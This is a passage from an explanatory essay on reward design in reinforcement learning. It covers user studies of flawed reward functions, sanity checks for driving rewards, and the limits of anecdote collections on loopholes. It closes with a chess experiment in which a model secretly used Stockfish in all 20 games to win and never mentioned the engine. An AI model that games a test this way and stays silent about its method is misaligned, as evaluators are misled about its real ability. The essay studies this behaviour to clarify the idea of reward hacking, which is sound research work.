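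One participant warned aloud that positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 per step for being in that state. In the hardest layout on this participant's grid, the food was nine steps from the water. The agent had a $0.9^9\approx39\%$ chance of reaching the food before it became thirsty, so it got more reward by staying at the water. Of all participants, 83% judged how good each state was on its own, and 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

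Booth and colleagues found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) fitted their reward to a particular learner. The 22 included only people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. The researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward these people had tried, and counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier one did much better with any of the three. This criterion would also count people who simply chose the worse of their ideas.

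Computer experiments give stronger evidence that a reward's success depends on the learner. Agents were trained on 5,196 different rewards, which were then ranked by task score. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. Each score was an average of only ten runs, so noise explains some of the difference. But one reward, retested over 1,000 runs, averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99, out of a possible 400,000. Designers who rerun training to check a surprising score should therefore change the learner's settings as well as the random seed.

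Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the learner. Designers can then change the second freely and use the first to judge the result.

Published research often doesn't make this separation. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving and judged that at least 13 rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as outcomes. They studied eight of these closely. None clearly separated the two kinds of reward, and only three reported the return their policies earned. Without the return, readers can't tell whether a car crashes often because training failed or because the reward was badly designed.

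To catch such problems, Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks. Four can identify a definite flaw:

- reward for a method instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged
- a preference for behaviour that people agree is worse
- too much tolerance of risk
- a loophole that learned policies exploit

The other four are warnings: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

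The check on risk asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 100 points, a crash costs 200 and staying parked earns nothing. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$, driving and parking are equally good when

$$100p-200(1-p)=0,$$

which gives $p=2/3$. This reward would therefore approve of a car that crashes on almost one trip in three. With trips of 10 km and crashes halfway, that is one crash every 25 km.

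Knox and colleagues calculated the acceptable crash rate under the only two driving rewards that scored staying parked above crashing. Even under the stricter one, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still be acceptable. A designer would learn very little about safety from a high score under that reward.

More recent work tries to quantify the comparison with human preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of rollouts. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this work from tuning rewards to learning them. The 2025 paper warns that the measure can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. The measure also can't reveal an exploit that is missing from the rollouts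 people compare.

### How much the anecdotes prove

Many cases where someone had to explain a surprising score come from Dharna and colleagues' collection of 26 anecdotes, which represents the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, though some of these add details to an already public episode. Firsthand accounts are good evidence that something happened but less reliable evidence of why. In one case, a network meant to challenge two agents equally seemed to favour one of them, and the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart.

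The collection can't show how common loopholes are. The team publicly asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and also approached people they thought had one. Researchers whose rewards worked as planned had nothing to submit. The same 26 anecdotes could have come from a field in which one project in a thousand has a loophole or one in which half of them do. Some of the anecdotes, including Move 37 and Krenn's experiment, aren't about loopholes.

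A study can estimate a rate only if it starts with a defined set of rewards and counts the sound ones too. Knox and colleagues did this only for a small group of driving papers, and Booth and colleagues only for an hour's work on a toy problem. Both studies also counted flawed rewards, not how often a learner exploits them.

### Whether "intended" has a clear meaning

To call a high score a loophole, someone must know what the designers intended. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking assumes a second, intended reward function, but designers may not have one. For example, Bora had no stated preference about the humanoid's waist until the robot twisted it.

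In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, not as a full statement of it. Designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind, so it may be a poor guide elsewhere, such as on a type of terrain they never considered. The paper's method infers which objectives the designer might have had and plans cautiously where those objectives differ. Booth and colleagues see their own results as support for this view, because many of the rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others.

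A chess test from November 2026 shows how much can depend on a task's wording. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's model Astra plays one game per run against a strong chess program. The prompt said the test measured "your ability to play chess", and only a win earned credit. Astra also had access to Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, and used it in all 20 games. It won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

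Minh Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short definition that described relying on one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or forbid any tools. Astra read it, played without Stockfish and lost all five games. If the new wording had made no difference, the chance that the only five games without the engine would all come after the change would be about 1 in 53,000.

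Minh Hoang looked for a shorter wording by trying 41 versions of the prompt three times each, then retesting the best five in ten new games each. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten. Astra used the engine in three games out of ten when a linked definition said only "Your own knowledge".

Minh Hoang argues that this weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke a rule, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. But the experiment doesn't show how Astra understood the first prompt, because a model that knew the engine was unwelcome might also stop using it once the instructions became clearer. Astra's silence about the engine is also ambiguous, since it might have been hiding its use of the engine or might have seen no reason to mention it.

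Brendan Long raised a more practical objection in a comment on the post. Someone who uses an AI system needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. Trying many wordings until one works doesn't help with a task they can attempt only once.

A trial run lets designers find the right wording before deployment. They can also make "intended" more precise by listing, before training, examples of behaviour they would accept and behaviour they would reject. For the chess test, one sentence about engines would have been enough. When a policy does something that isn't on either list, the people affected by the result should judge that behaviour, preferably before they see the policy's score.
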